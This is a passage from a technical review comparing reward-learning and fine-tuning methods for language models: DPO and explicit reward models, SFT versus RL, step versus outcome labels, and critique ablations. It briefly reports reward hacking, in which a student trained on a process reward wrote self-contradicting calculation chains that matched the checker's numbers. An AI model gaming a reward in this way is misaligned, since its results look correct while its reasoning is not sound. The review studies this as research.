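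Some evidence supports this explanation. Reward models much smaller than the student picked the best of several summaries almost as well as reward models of the student's size, and larger ones did no better. If the explanation is right, the online advantage should also vanish when judging is as hard as generating, and Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first had the models write two-word summaries, which take almost no planning, and the advantage fell to about one point at most. They then rewarded summaries for overlapping with a particular human-written summary, word for word and in order, and online training gave no improvement. Judging by that standard requires knowing the reference summary, and a model that knows it can write it out.

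Both tests change more than the difficulty of judging. Two-word summaries also limit how much the student's samples can differ from the training data, so the coverage theory might predict the same result. With the overlap score, the reward model has to predict the text of a summary it isn't given, and almost any theory would predict that training against a poor reward model doesn't help.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) gives the idea firmer mathematical support. Suppose the true reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, the error in the recovered reward is at most on the order of $k \log d / n$ for an explicit reward model and at least on the order of $d/n$ for DPO. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, and ignoring constants, these bounds are about $69/n$ and $1{,}000/n$. DPO can do better, however, if the reward model is too limited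 to represent the preferences.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents the sharpest challenge. A model trained with DPO can also judge responses, using a reward based on the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in its loss. The paper compares these implicit reward models with ordinary explicit ones trained from the same starting models, with the same data and loss. One task was to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check and, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. The implicit model judged 99.3% of new pairs correctly and the explicit model 98.0%, yet the implicit model couldn't generate a single correct cycle. This is possible because its reward depends on the relative change in a route's probability. If training raises the probability of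 a correct route from one in a billion to two in a billion, the route gets a good score, but the model still almost never generates it.

So a model can learn to judge through DPO without learning to generate, and in this task using DPO didn't make its judgments less accurate. Razin and colleagues trace the usual weakness of implicit reward models to their reliance on particular words. An explicit model scores an internal representation of the whole response, which tends to be similar for two phrasings of the same idea. An implicit model adds up the log-probabilities of specific tokens, so making one phrasing more likely can make another less likely. In one experiment, they trained both kinds of model to prefer responses that agree with a statement. On paraphrases of those responses, the explicit models were right every time and the implicit models only about 2% of the time. With ordinary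 chat data, explicit models did better on paraphrased and translated responses, but no better on new subjects such as mathematics and code.

This partly answers the question, left open in *Direct Preference Optimization*, of how DPO generalises compared with an explicit reward model. The sixth explanation could still hold for summaries, where the simple judging rule might matter. On either account, the explicit model often learns more from the same comparisons, which is an effect of mechanism.

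### Learning a reward from demonstrations

Demonstrations come without rejected responses, so a reward model has nothing to compare them with. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, fill the gap with the student's own responses. Given a demonstration $y$ and a response $\tilde y$ from the student, they solve

$$\max_\theta \min_\pi\; \mathbb E\left[\frac{r_\theta(x,y) - r_\theta(x,\tilde y)}{\beta} + \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\right].$$

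The reward model, with parameters $\theta$, learns to score the demonstration above the student's response. The student then learns to get higher rewards without moving too far from the reference model, and the two steps alternate. Like DPO, a second version has no separate reward model.

In one test, models were trained only on the preferred responses from a preference dataset. After SFT, the student gave higher probability to the rejected responses than to the preferred ones on held-out pairs. Both new methods reversed this, although they also used no rejected responses in training. On a set of general benchmarks, the approach raised the average from 59.47% to 61.03%.

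Some of the gain may come from regularisation. Li, Li and colleagues give a toy case with three equally likely replies, only one of which is demonstrated. SFT eventually puts all the probability on that reply. Their method limits how much reward a reply can receive. With a limit of $2\beta$, the demonstrated reply gets 79% of the probability and each of the others about 11%. This protects what the model had already learned, but adding a penalty for drifting from the starting model would do something similar for ordinary SFT.

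It's also unclear how much the contrast itself contributes. SPIN, a closely related method, treats each demonstration as preferred and a sample from the student as rejected. Swamy and colleagues prove that with a linear loss and fresh samples, its average update is identical to that of SFT. Pushing down the student's own samples has no effect on average, because

$$\mathbb E_{y \sim \pi}[\nabla \log \pi(y)] = \sum_y \nabla \pi(y) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

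Any improvement over SFT must therefore come from something else, such as a nonlinear loss, samples from an older version of the student, or the reference model. DITTO, which also contrasts demonstrations with samples from earlier rounds, has all three.

Later methods extract a reward after SFT has finished. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove that SFT is a special case of a method for inferring rewards from behaviour, so a model trained with SFT already contains a reward for every token. They recover this reward by comparing the model with a baseline, then use it for RL. With no new data, the resulting models consistently beat the original SFT models on instruction-following tests. *Self-Rewarding PPO* (2025) also trains on-policy from demonstrations alone.

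*RLSR* (2025) uses the demonstrations to compute a reward. The student writes a new response, which is scored by its similarity to the human one. Similarity is measured with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. No one has to write or label anything more. But the embedding model learned which texts are similar from its own training data, and SFT has no access to that knowledge because it isn't in the demonstrations. The two methods therefore use the same annotations but not quite the same information.

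### Does RL generalise better than SFT?

The same mismatch is more serious in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), the best-known comparison of RL and SFT. The study trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks and then tested it under changed rules. In a card game, the model had to write an equation that used four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in training, and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model trained with compass directions and had to use "left" and "right" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule. The table gives success rates under the new rules for the card game, and the share of correct steps for navigation.

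| Task | Before | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

RL and SFT didn't use the same information. In the RL runs, a program gave a score and a written comment on every attempt, and the model could use the comments to try again. It could get this feedback on as many new attempts as the computing budget allowed. SFT used only finished examples, none of which addressed the model's own mistakes. The RL runs also started from a model that had been through some SFT, so they benefited from demonstrations too.

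However, the program applied only the training rule, so its verdicts contained no information about the new one. Missing information is therefore a poor explanation for the fall from 80.8% to 1.3%. More likely, the SFT model kept answering "north" when the prompt asked for "left" or "right". *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) argues more broadly that many such comparisons measure whether training damages existing abilities rather than whether it teaches new ones that generalise. They also tend to mix differences in optimisation, data quality and model capability.

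One group of replies changes the SFT data. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that ordinary SFT can match or beat RL on new variants when the training data are suitable, and attributes many of the failures to restricted datasets. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) filters the SFT data to try to close the gap for models that process images. These results count against the claim that SFT can only memorise, but they don't settle which method makes better use of equal information, because a better dataset may contain more information.

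*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) keeps the demonstrations fixed and changes one line of the objective. It multiplies each token's loss by the probability the student already gives that token, treating the weight as a constant. In the earlier example, "68" had a probability of 0.2, so it would get a fifth of its usual weight, while a token at 0.9 would keep nine-tenths. The student therefore learns less from low-probability tokens. This seems counterproductive for "68", which the student needs to learn, but many low-probability tokens reflect only another writer's style. The method beat standard SFT on difficult benchmarks. Because both methods trained on the same text, the gain has to come from the mechanism.

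### Whose solutions matter

The most informative reply is by Hou and colleagues, whose matching of SFT and RL by number of attempts came up earlier. They also varied who wrote the SFT solutions. Their averages on 12 tests outside mathematics, where the base model scored 33.8 and RL reached 43.8, were:

| Author of the SFT solutions | One correct solution per problem | As many attempts as RL used |
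|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, a stronger model | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| The student after RL | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| Best mixture of the two | 40.1 | 44.4 |

Additional attempts from the RL-trained student added 5.0 points, but those from the stronger model added only 1.8. The best mixtures contained 70% of the RL-trained student's solutions at the smaller size and 90% at the larger. The larger mixture's lead over RL is too small to mean much, since Hou and colleagues trained only once per condition.

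RL's only outside information was the answer key. SFT on Qwen3-14B's attempts used both the answer key, with which Hou and colleagues sorted right solutions from wrong ones, and the work of a more capable model. SFT therefore had more outside information than RL but scored 7.1 points lower, so information doesn't explain RL's advantage in this comparison. Solutions close to what the student would write itself seem to be easier to learn from, or less damaging.

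Hou and colleagues also checked whether the larger datasets helped only because they allowed more training. Three passes over the correct solutions alone took nearly as much computation as one pass over all the attempts, but gave worse results outside mathematics. The researchers suggest that larger sets contain more of the rare solution methods. A model labelled 138 methods in the solutions, from parity arguments to generating functions. When the researchers removed solutions that used the rarer methods, the trained student used those methods less often on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and the number of correct answers using them fell from 108 to 40.

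MMLU-Pro also accounts for much of RL's apparent advantage. Its questions have up to ten options, so guessing should score about 10%. The base model scored 9.2%, and SFT on one Qwen3-14B solution per problem reduced that to 1.1%, which suggests that the model often failed to give an answer in the expected form. RL scored 45.7%. A variant of the test shows a similar pattern. Without these two tests, RL averages 44.7, the small mixture averages 44.5, and SFT on one solution per problem from the RL-trained student averages 43.2. RL's lead over the mixture shrinks from 3.7 points to 0.2, even though SFT used one solution per problem and RL used eight attempts.

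## Step labels and outcome labels on the same solutions

Hou and colleagues used an answer key to give each solution one label. Labels for every step would contain more information but are much harder to obtain. Researchers have compared the two kinds of label since 2022, mainly by training reward models on them.

An outcome reward model learns to predict whether a whole solution is correct, and a process reward model learns to predict whether each step is. The usual test is best-of-N selection. A fixed model writes N solutions to each problem, the reward model picks the one it scores highest, and the researchers count how often that solution has the right answer. An outcome model's score is normally its prediction at the end of the solution. A process model gives each step a score, and the researchers must combine these, usually by multiplying them or taking the lowest.

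Suppose a process model gives the three steps of the faulty solution to 17 × 24 probabilities of 0.95, 0.10 and 0.90 of being correct. The product is about 0.09. A rival solution with 0.90 for every step has a product of 0.73, so the process model picks the rival. This test measures how much the reward model learned from its labels. It doesn't involve training the student, so it may not show how much a student would learn from the reward model.

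### Similar answers, different reasoning

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school word problems and measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. Trace error is the share of solutions with a correct answer in which human raters found at least one wrong step.

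The outcome-based method prompted the model with five worked examples, then trained it on its own solutions that reached the right answer. The process-based method was SFT on human-written solutions. Each trained model wrote 96 solutions per test problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them.

| Trained on | Choice among 96 solutions | Final-answer error (%) | Trace error (%) |
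|---|---|---|---|
| Its own right-answer solutions | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Its own right-answer solutions | Outcome model | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome model | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Human-written solutions | Process model | 14.1 | 3.5 |

The best-known finding, from the first two rows, is that final-answer errors were nearly the same, but the model trained on outcomes was more likely to reach right answers through wrong steps. The trace error figures are rough because they come from 200 solutions per model and the raters often disagreed. The 19.8 would be 7.9 if both raters had to find an error and 31.7 if one was enough. These rows also compare outcome labels with demonstrations, which contain hundreds of tokens per problem, while an answer contains only a handful.

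Only the last two rows compare outcome labels with step labels, and the differences are small. The process model's final-answer error was 0.7 points lower and its trace error 0.9 points lower, although it also had more information. It started from the outcome model, which had trained on 96 solutions per problem, and then trained on 1,560 more solutions with step labels from annotators who could see the reference solution.

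One reason may be that the outcome model had already learned to check steps. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but only 77% of the time with the outcome labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for the model than working out the answer internally. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to the right answer.

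Their results also include a comparison of two feedback mechanisms with nearly the same information. Two models started from the same five examples and used no labels except final answers. One trained on its own solutions that reached the right answer, and the other on its own solutions that the outcome model scored highest. In both cases, the outcome model chose among solutions at test time. Trace error was 12.4% for the first model and 5.5% for the second, and final-answer error was 16.6% and 13.8%. Passing the same labels through a reward model made them more useful, as in Swamy and colleagues' experiments with preferences.

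### Labels that stop at the first error

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) made step labels popular, and the researchers were unusually careful about information when they designed the study. They used MATH, a set of competition problems much harder than grade-school ones, and built their main reward models from GPT-4. Human labellers judged about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. The labellers knew the final answer but did not see a reference solution, so that they would not favour one route to the answer.

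The labels stop at the first wrong step. For a correct solution, the step labels and the outcome label therefore contain the same information, that everything is right. For an incorrect solution, both reveal that there is a mistake, and the step labels add only its location, which is a few bits of information at most. Stopping at the first mistake also avoids having to judge the later steps. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that the meaning of a "correct" step can become ambiguous once an error has occurred. In the faulty solution to 17 × 24, for example, the last step adds 340 and 78 correctly, but 78 is wrong.

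Choosing from 1,860 solutions per problem, the process model picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 test problems. This was well ahead of the outcome model, which was only slightly better than a majority vote. On 234 recent questions from science exams and mathematics competitions, with 100 solutions each, the process model scored 72.9%, the outcome model 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

These results don't isolate the effect of the labels, because the two reward models trained on different solutions. The outcome model trained on more than ten times as many, sampled at random. The process model trained mostly on solutions that an earlier version of it had rated highly despite their wrong answers. Lightman and colleagues recognised the problem and ran a second experiment with much smaller models.

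A small model generated up to 200 solutions per problem, and the researchers labelled the same solutions in three ways. In two of the three ways, the large process model from the first experiment provided the labels in place of human labellers.

| Label | Source | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict per step, up to the first error | Large process model | Whether there is an error, and where the first one is |
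| One verdict per solution, positive only if every step passes | Large process model | Whether there is an error |
| One verdict per solution | Final-answer check | Whether the answer is right |

The last two labels differ on false positives, which are solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning. Suppose a student calculates 17 × 4 = 78 and then writes 340 + 78 = 408, so that the two errors cancel out. The answer check marks the solution as correct, and training on that label teaches the reward model to score both errors as correct. The large process model can mark the solution as wrong, and its step labels also place the first error at 17 × 4.

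Lightman and colleagues trained reward models on each set of labels and had them choose among 500 solutions to each problem. Step labels gave the best results at every amount of data. The large model's outcome labels came second, noticeably ahead of the labels from the answer check.

The two kinds of outcome label have the same form and cover the same solutions. They differ only in what their source knows, so the difference in their results is an information effect. The advantage of step labels over outcome labels from the same model is closer to a pure effect of showing where the error is, which is also information. Lightman and colleagues explain that a model trained on outcome labels has to infer where an incorrect solution went wrong.

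Two other differences could account for part of the gap. A process model multiplies many predictions to score a solution, whereas an outcome model makes one. The outcome labels may also have been noisier. The large model labeled a step wrong if it assigned more than a 20% chance to an error, so a single false alarm in a long solution made the outcome label wrong, while the labels on the earlier steps stayed correct. A useful control would put the negative label on a random step of each wrong solution, which would keep the label format and the outcome information but remove information about where the error is.

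It's debatable which outcome baseline is fair. Lightman and colleagues prefer the large model's verdicts because they think MATH overstates the problem of false positives. Those verdicts are the right baseline for testing whether the location of an error helps. For a developer who has an answer key but no trusted judge of reasoning, the realistic alternative to step labels is the answer check. Step labels add more over that baseline because they also catch false positives.

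Knowing where the error is matters most for solutions whose final answers are already known to be wrong, because an outcome label would add nothing. In another experiment, the researchers mainly labelled solutions that had wrong answers but scored highly with a small reward model. They estimate that this selection made step labels about 2.6 times as data-efficient.

The apparent conflict with the earlier study may come from the amount of data. Lightman and colleagues point out that, in their own results, a small amount of process supervision performs about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision. Uesato and colleagues compared roughly those amounts. Solutions to competition problems are also longer, so they have more steps where an error could go unnoticed.

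### Step labels outside mathematics

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, trained process and outcome models under a common protocol. Among models that output a score directly, the process model did better in mathematics, with human step labels, but the two performed about equally across 14 subjects, including law and health. Among models that wrote out an analysis before their verdict, the outcome version was the most reliable of all the models tested, and the process version was not competitive.

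One likely reason is the source of the labels. Step labels help only if they locate errors correctly, and here a 70-billion-parameter language model wrote them because labels from experts in 14 subjects would be expensive. The outcome labels still came from an answer key. When Lee and colleagues deliberately added errors to the human step labels in mathematics, the process model that outputs scores was particularly sensitive to them.

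Process models are also more likely to wrongly reject long solutions. If a process model wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, a correct ten-step solution passes every check 82% of the time, but a correct fifty-step solution does so only 36% of the time. A solution may also contain a mistake that a later step corrects. A process model that stops at the first error will reject that solution, even though the final answer is right. Lee and colleagues found, both in theory and in practice, that process models make more errors as solutions get longer.

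*Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) found a similar limit within a single reward model. The model's training data had step labels for mathematics and only outcome labels for everything else. The model consistently beat an outcome model on MATH-500, but not on graduate-level science questions or programming. This fits the view that the step labels brought the benefit, though the model may simply have been better at the subject it was trained on most.

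The largest reported advantage of step labels is in tool use, but it is also the most fragile. *ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 485 tasks that require a model to combine tools such as web search, a calculator and stock data. To create training data for reward models, GPT-4o judged each step of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's attempts at similar tasks and rewrote the wrong steps. GPT-4o was therefore the source of both kinds of label, which were pairs of original and rewritten steps for the process model and pairs of whole attempts for the outcome model.

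Each reward model then chose among 30 attempts at each task. When the original Llama model wrote the attempts, the process model picked a correct one 42.7% of the time and the outcome model 23.9%. When a version trained on GPT-4o's corrected attempts wrote them, the process model picked a correct one 60.3% of the time and the outcome model about 49%.

However, the 60.3% depends on how the researchers combined the step scores:

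| How the process model scores an attempt | Correct choices (%) |
|---|---|
| Highest step score | 60.3 |
| Average step score | 25.7 |
| Lowest step score | 23.7 |
| Product of step scores | 23.1 |

With any method but the first, the process model would have lost to the outcome model by more than 20 points. In Lightman and colleagues' large-scale experiment, by contrast, four ways of combining the scores gave results between 77.4% and 78.2%. Taking the highest score is also a strange way to check a chain of reasoning, because a solution with one excellent step can score well however many bad steps it contains. Nath and colleagues explain that attempts often recover from wrong steps, and that the highest score tends to come late in an attempt, when it better predicts success. If so, their process model may have succeeded by working much like an outcome model.

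Finer labels didn't help either. Each step consisted of a thought, a choice of tool and an input to the tool. When the researchers labelled these parts separately, accuracy fell to between 45.7% and 49.5%, which was not clearly better than the outcome model. The process model also had more chances to score higher than the outcome model, because the researchers tried several kinds of step label and several ways of combining scores, then reported the version that scored best on the test tasks. The result depends so much on that choice that the cause of the process model's advantage is undetermined.

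### Step labels computed from outcomes

Human step labels are expensive, so researchers soon looked for ways to compute them from final answers. Jia and colleagues note that training a process reward model doesn't necessarily require process labels. By the data-processing inequality, step labels computed this way can't contain more information about the task than the answer key and the models that process it, so any gain over outcome labels must come from making that information easier to use.

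*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) labels each step by having a language model continue the solution from that point eight times. The step counts as good if at least one continuation reaches the right answer. After "17 × 20 = 340", perhaps six of the eight continuations will reach 408. After "17 × 4 = 78", most likely none will, and the step gets a negative label. But if one continuation corrects the mistake and reaches 408, the step counts as good.

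*Math-Shepherd* checked 160 steps by hand and found that labels based on four continuations were 86% accurate. Accuracy fell with more continuations, probably because lucky recoveries from wrong steps became more common. The labels also differ from human ones in what they measure. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) describes them as estimates of future success, which makes the reward model a kind of value model. It gives low scores to valid steps that lead nowhere and high scores to invalid steps that do no harm.

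The researchers trained process and outcome models on the same 440,000 or so solutions. When choosing among 256 solutions from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the process model scored 44.5% on MATH problems and the outcome model scored 40.4%. With solutions from two other models, the process model's advantage on MATH was 2.3 and 1.7 points. On grade-school problems, its advantage was between 0.7 and 1.4 points. The process model also gave better results as the reward for reinforcement learning with PPO. Mistral 7B reached 33.0% on MATH with step rewards and 31.3% with the outcome model. On grade-school problems, it reached 84.1% with step rewards and 81.8% with the outcome model.

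These comparisons match the solutions and the answer key but not the amount of sampling. Labeling the steps of a ten-step solution takes 80 continuations, while labeling its outcome takes none. The same computation could have produced many more solutions with outcome labels. *Math-Shepherd* offers some evidence that these wouldn't close the gap. Its process model was about 4 points ahead with only 10,000 training solutions, and the paper suggests that it also had the higher ceiling as the data grew. But the outcome model didn't get the extra data that equal computation would have produced.

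*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) counts the computation. Its method needs no continuations. It trains a language model $\pi$ on outcome labels with the same form of reward that DPO uses, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The logarithm of a response's probability is a sum over its tokens, so the reward for the whole response splits into a reward for each step $y_t$:

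$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

If training has halved the probability of "17 × 4 = 78" relative to the reference model, that step gets a negative reward of $\beta \ln 0.5$. No one has to label the step. Yuan and colleagues prove that the sum of these rewards up to step $t$ is a kind of average of the final reward over all the ways the reference model could continue:

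$$\sum_{i \le t} r_i = \beta \log \mathbb E_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid y_{\le t})}\left[e^{r(y)/\beta}\right].$$

So the method directly computes something similar to what *Math-Shepherd* estimates by sampling. The equation follows from the definition of the reward, so it holds for any two language models, trained or not. It guarantees that the step rewards are consistent with the model's own reward for whole responses, but not that this reward is accurate.

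Yuan and colleagues retrained the competing methods on the same problems and solutions, then had each reward model choose among 4, 16 or 64 solutions to MATH problems written by three models. The version trained with DPO averaged 50.4% accuracy, and their reimplementation of *Math-Shepherd* averaged 47.8% while using at least 40 times as much computation to label the data and train. A version with a simpler loss, which doesn't need pairs of right and wrong solutions, averaged 48.4%. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model that all these reward models started from averaged 45.8% without further training, using its own probabilities as the score, so *Math-Shepherd*'s labels added only 2 points.

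Yuan and colleagues also gave the DPO version *Math-Shepherd*'s step labels in a second round of training, and its average went from 50.4% to 50.1%. (The paper prints 49.3 and 49.2, which don't match the nine scores in each row.) Once the reward model had learned from the outcomes, step labels computed from the same outcomes added nothing. They caution that the sampled labels were noisy and that a different training algorithm might have made better use of them.

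In this comparison, sampled step labels don't look worthwhile at equal cost, and changing the feedback mechanism improves results with outcome labels alone. The main comparison has no ordinary outcome model trained on the same data, so it doesn't show how much of the 50.4% comes from scoring step by step and how much from using DPO.

### Relabelling with an outcome model

*AutoPSV*, by Lu, Dou and colleagues (2024), offers another way to label steps with less effort, and it gives an unusually direct test of whether derived labels contain new information. It trains an outcome model to estimate, after each step, the chance that the final answer will be right. If this estimate falls by more than half at some step, the method labels that step and every later one as wrong. For example, if the estimate falls from 0.8 after "17 × 20 = 340" to 0.2 after "17 × 4 = 78", a drop of 75%, the method marks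 the second step as the first error.

This requires only one pass of the outcome model over each solution, which takes 273 tokens for an average MATH solution, compared with 21,626 for sampled continuations. The two kinds of label were about equally useful in Lu and colleagues' tests, so nearly all that sampling was unnecessary.

They then used the labels in two ways. When they continued to train the outcome model on its own step labels, its accuracy at choosing among five solutions rose slightly:

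| Model that wrote the solutions | Problems | Outcome model | After training on its step labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Grade-school | 61.2 | 61.4 |
| Mixtral | Grade-school | 74.9 | 76.0 |
| Qwen 72B | Grade-school | 84.9 | 85.2 |
| Mistral 7B | MATH | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| Mixtral | MATH | 15.2 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 72B | MATH | 38.9 | 39.4 |

When they instead trained a new model on the relabelled data, it scored 1.3 to 2.7 points lower on grade-school problems than the outcome model that produced the labels, as one would expect from the data-processing inequality. The small improvements in the table may come from the extra training or from an easier training target.

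The labels were more useful on new problems. An outcome model can label steps without an answer key, so Lu and colleagues added 7,000 model-written problems with no known answers. Accuracy on grade-school problems rose by another 1.6 to 2.1 points. The new problems gave the reward model more training data, although the information about correctness still came from the answers to the original problems.

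*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes many more ways to infer step rewards from outcomes or from a model's own judgments. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) proposes a reinforcement learning method that rewards the learner for reaching situations that earlier successful attempts passed through, and penalises it for reaching those that earlier failures passed through. This method would suit a matched comparison well because it uses only recorded outcomes, so any gain over the plain outcome reward on the same attempts would come from the feedback mechanism.

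### Step rewards on top of an answer check

Reinforcement learning on final answers alone has become the usual way to train reasoning models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, says that outcome rewards are easy to obtain and scale well wherever a program can check the answer. *VeriGate* (2026) says that a reliable answer check is hard to game, whereas a learned process model can be biased and a student may learn to exploit its mistakes. For anyone with an answer check, step rewards are now worth adding only if they improve on the check alone by enough to justify the extra work.

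In mathematics, step rewards barely improve on outcome rewards when the comparison counts the computing used to run the reward model. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter student with GRPO under a fixed computing budget that covered its attempts, its updates and any reward model. The student's average accuracy on 500 grade-school and MATH problems was 70.8% with the answer check alone and 71.4% with a 7-billion-parameter process reward model. That is a difference of three problems, and the sampling error of each score is about two percentage points.

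The process model was larger than the student and added its own knowledge. Its feedback therefore combined better information with a finer signal, but there was still no clear gain. The budget also excluded training the process model. However, Wilhelm and Kao used few training runs and only two attempts per problem, and they selected the best of several ways to divide the budget. The experiment can rule out a large advantage in this setting but not a small one.

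Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, report a much larger gap. They trained a student with only 0.5 billion parameters on grade-school problems, again with GRPO. Accuracy was 63.7% with a process reward and 53.8% with an outcome reward. Both runs had the same number of attempts and updates.

But the two rewards used very different information. The process reward compared the student's intermediate calculations with those in the reference solution. For 17 × 24, the outcome reward uses only the final answer, 408, while the process reward also uses the intermediate results, 340 and 68. To match the information, the experiment would need to give the outcome-trained student the worked solutions by another route, such as SFT.

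The process reward is the share of steps that match, so GRPO receives one number for the whole attempt and, despite the reward's name, no information about which step was wrong. The likely benefit is partial credit, since a wrong attempt that gets 340 right can still score higher than one that gets nothing right. An outcome reward gives no training signal when all five attempts in a group are wrong, which will happen often with a very small model.

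Results from mixing the two rewards make the size of the gain look less certain. A process weight of 0.9 gave 61.1% and a weight of 0.5 gave 57.4%, but a weight of 0.1 gave 49.3%, 4.5 points below the outcome reward alone. Palandye and colleagues suggest that the two rewards conflict at that setting. The drop could also mean that results vary by several points from run to run.

Other recent results suggest that step rewards help most when outcomes give a poor signal. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) found that on abductive logic tasks, which involve inferring an explanation, training on outcomes alone made a model worse than it had been after pretraining. Giving a weight of 0.2 to whether the reasoning matched the expected trace reversed the decline. Here too, the process reward used information that the outcome reward lacked.

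Agents that take long sequences of actions are another promising case. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to operate a web browser, a spreadsheet and a presentation program. Averaged over three runs, GRPO with the outcome reward raised the model's success rate by 7.8 points, and adding process rewards from a judge model raised it by another 4.1.

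In the same experiment, process rewards from a different judge, used in training in the same way, beat the outcome reward by only 1.0 point. About three quarters of the 4.1-point gain therefore came from better judgments of the agent's actions, so this advantage is mostly due to information.

Step labels are more clearly useful when a right answer isn't enough. A tutor or medical adviser has to give sound reasons, and an answer check can't detect unsound reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. But a process reward helps with this only if it measures soundness. In Palandye and colleagues' experiment, the student trained with a process reward got more answers right than the one trained with an outcome reward, but its reasoning was logically well formed in only 10 of 45 sampled solutions, compared with 18 for the outcome-trained student. The process reward checked for matching numbers,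 and the student learned to write long chains of calculations that often contradicted one another.

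## Removing or replacing parts of a critique

A critique can mark a solution as wrong, locate and explain the mistake, and give the correction or even the final answer. When critiques help, any of these parts could be responsible. The simplest way to find out which ones are is to remove or replace one part and keep the rest the same.

### Critiques of the wrong problem

Kapusuzoglu and colleagues did this with the text of the critique. They train student models to write the teacher's improved solution from an input that includes the student's own attempt and a critique. At test time, the input is only the problem.

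For about 10,000 problems, they kept the attempts and the improved solutions fixed and varied only the critique. One training set had the real critiques, another had critiques of unrelated problems, and a third used the same critique throughout: "The answer is incorrect. Please review and provide a corrected solution." The table gives average scores over three training runs.

| Critique in the training input | MATH-500 | AMC23 | AIME 2024 |
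|---|---|---|---|
| Real critique of the attempt | 55.5 | 31.7 | 12.2 |
| Generic sentence | 54.0 | 26.7 | 7.8 |
| Critique of another problem | 53.3 | 18.3 | 6.7 |

Real critiques gave the best results on all three tests, so the content of the critique matters. But they beat the generic sentence by only two problems out of 40 on AMC23 and slightly more than one out of 30 on AIME 2024. On grade-school problems, the three sets gave nearly identical scores.

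The student appears to have been Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, which scored 50.6 on MATH-500 and 22.5 on AMC23 before training. If so, the generic sentence was enough to produce about 70% of the improvement on MATH-500 and a little under half on AMC23.

The measured benefit of real critiques depends heavily on the choice of placebo. On AMC23, real critiques beat critiques of other problems by 13.4 points but beat the generic sentence by only 5. Irrelevant critiques seem to do harm, since they left the student below its starting score on that test, so comparing real critiques with them exaggerates the value of the real ones. The generic sentence is also an imperfect control, because it is much shorter than a real critique and still provides an outcome label by marking the attempt as wrong.

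The teacher based the improved solutions on the real critiques, and the student learned to write those solutions in every condition, so it always received much of what the teacher had noticed about its mistakes. The experiment therefore measures only what a critique adds when it also appears in the input.

Some of these critiques are close to demonstrations. In one example in the paper, the student has to find the mass of some nitride ions and assumes 7 electrons per ion instead of 10. The critique corrects this and redoes the whole calculation, including the final mass of about 5.6 grams. The improved solution repeats the same steps. Replacing this critique with the generic sentence removes a worked solution as well as a diagnosis. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues argue that students don't just copy, because critiques and improved solutions share only 5.7% of their pairs of adjacent tokens. But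 that measure can't rule out leaked answers, because an answer may be a single number.

In a separate experiment, they also removed the critique entirely and report a drop of "up to 114%" on AMC23. A score can't fall by more than 100%, so they presumably mean that the full method scored 114% higher. The full method scored 37.5 in the main experiment, which would fit a score of 17.5 without critiques, or 15 problems solved with critiques and 7 without.

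This 20-point difference is four times the loss from switching to the generic sentence. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the main experiment used ten times as many problems. But if the pattern holds at equal size, most of the loss from removing critiques comes from something other than the missing diagnosis. Without a critique, nothing in the student's input marks a wrong attempt as wrong before the improved solution begins. Even an uninformative request for a correction might help the student treat the attempt as something to fix.

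### A new attempt from the point of error

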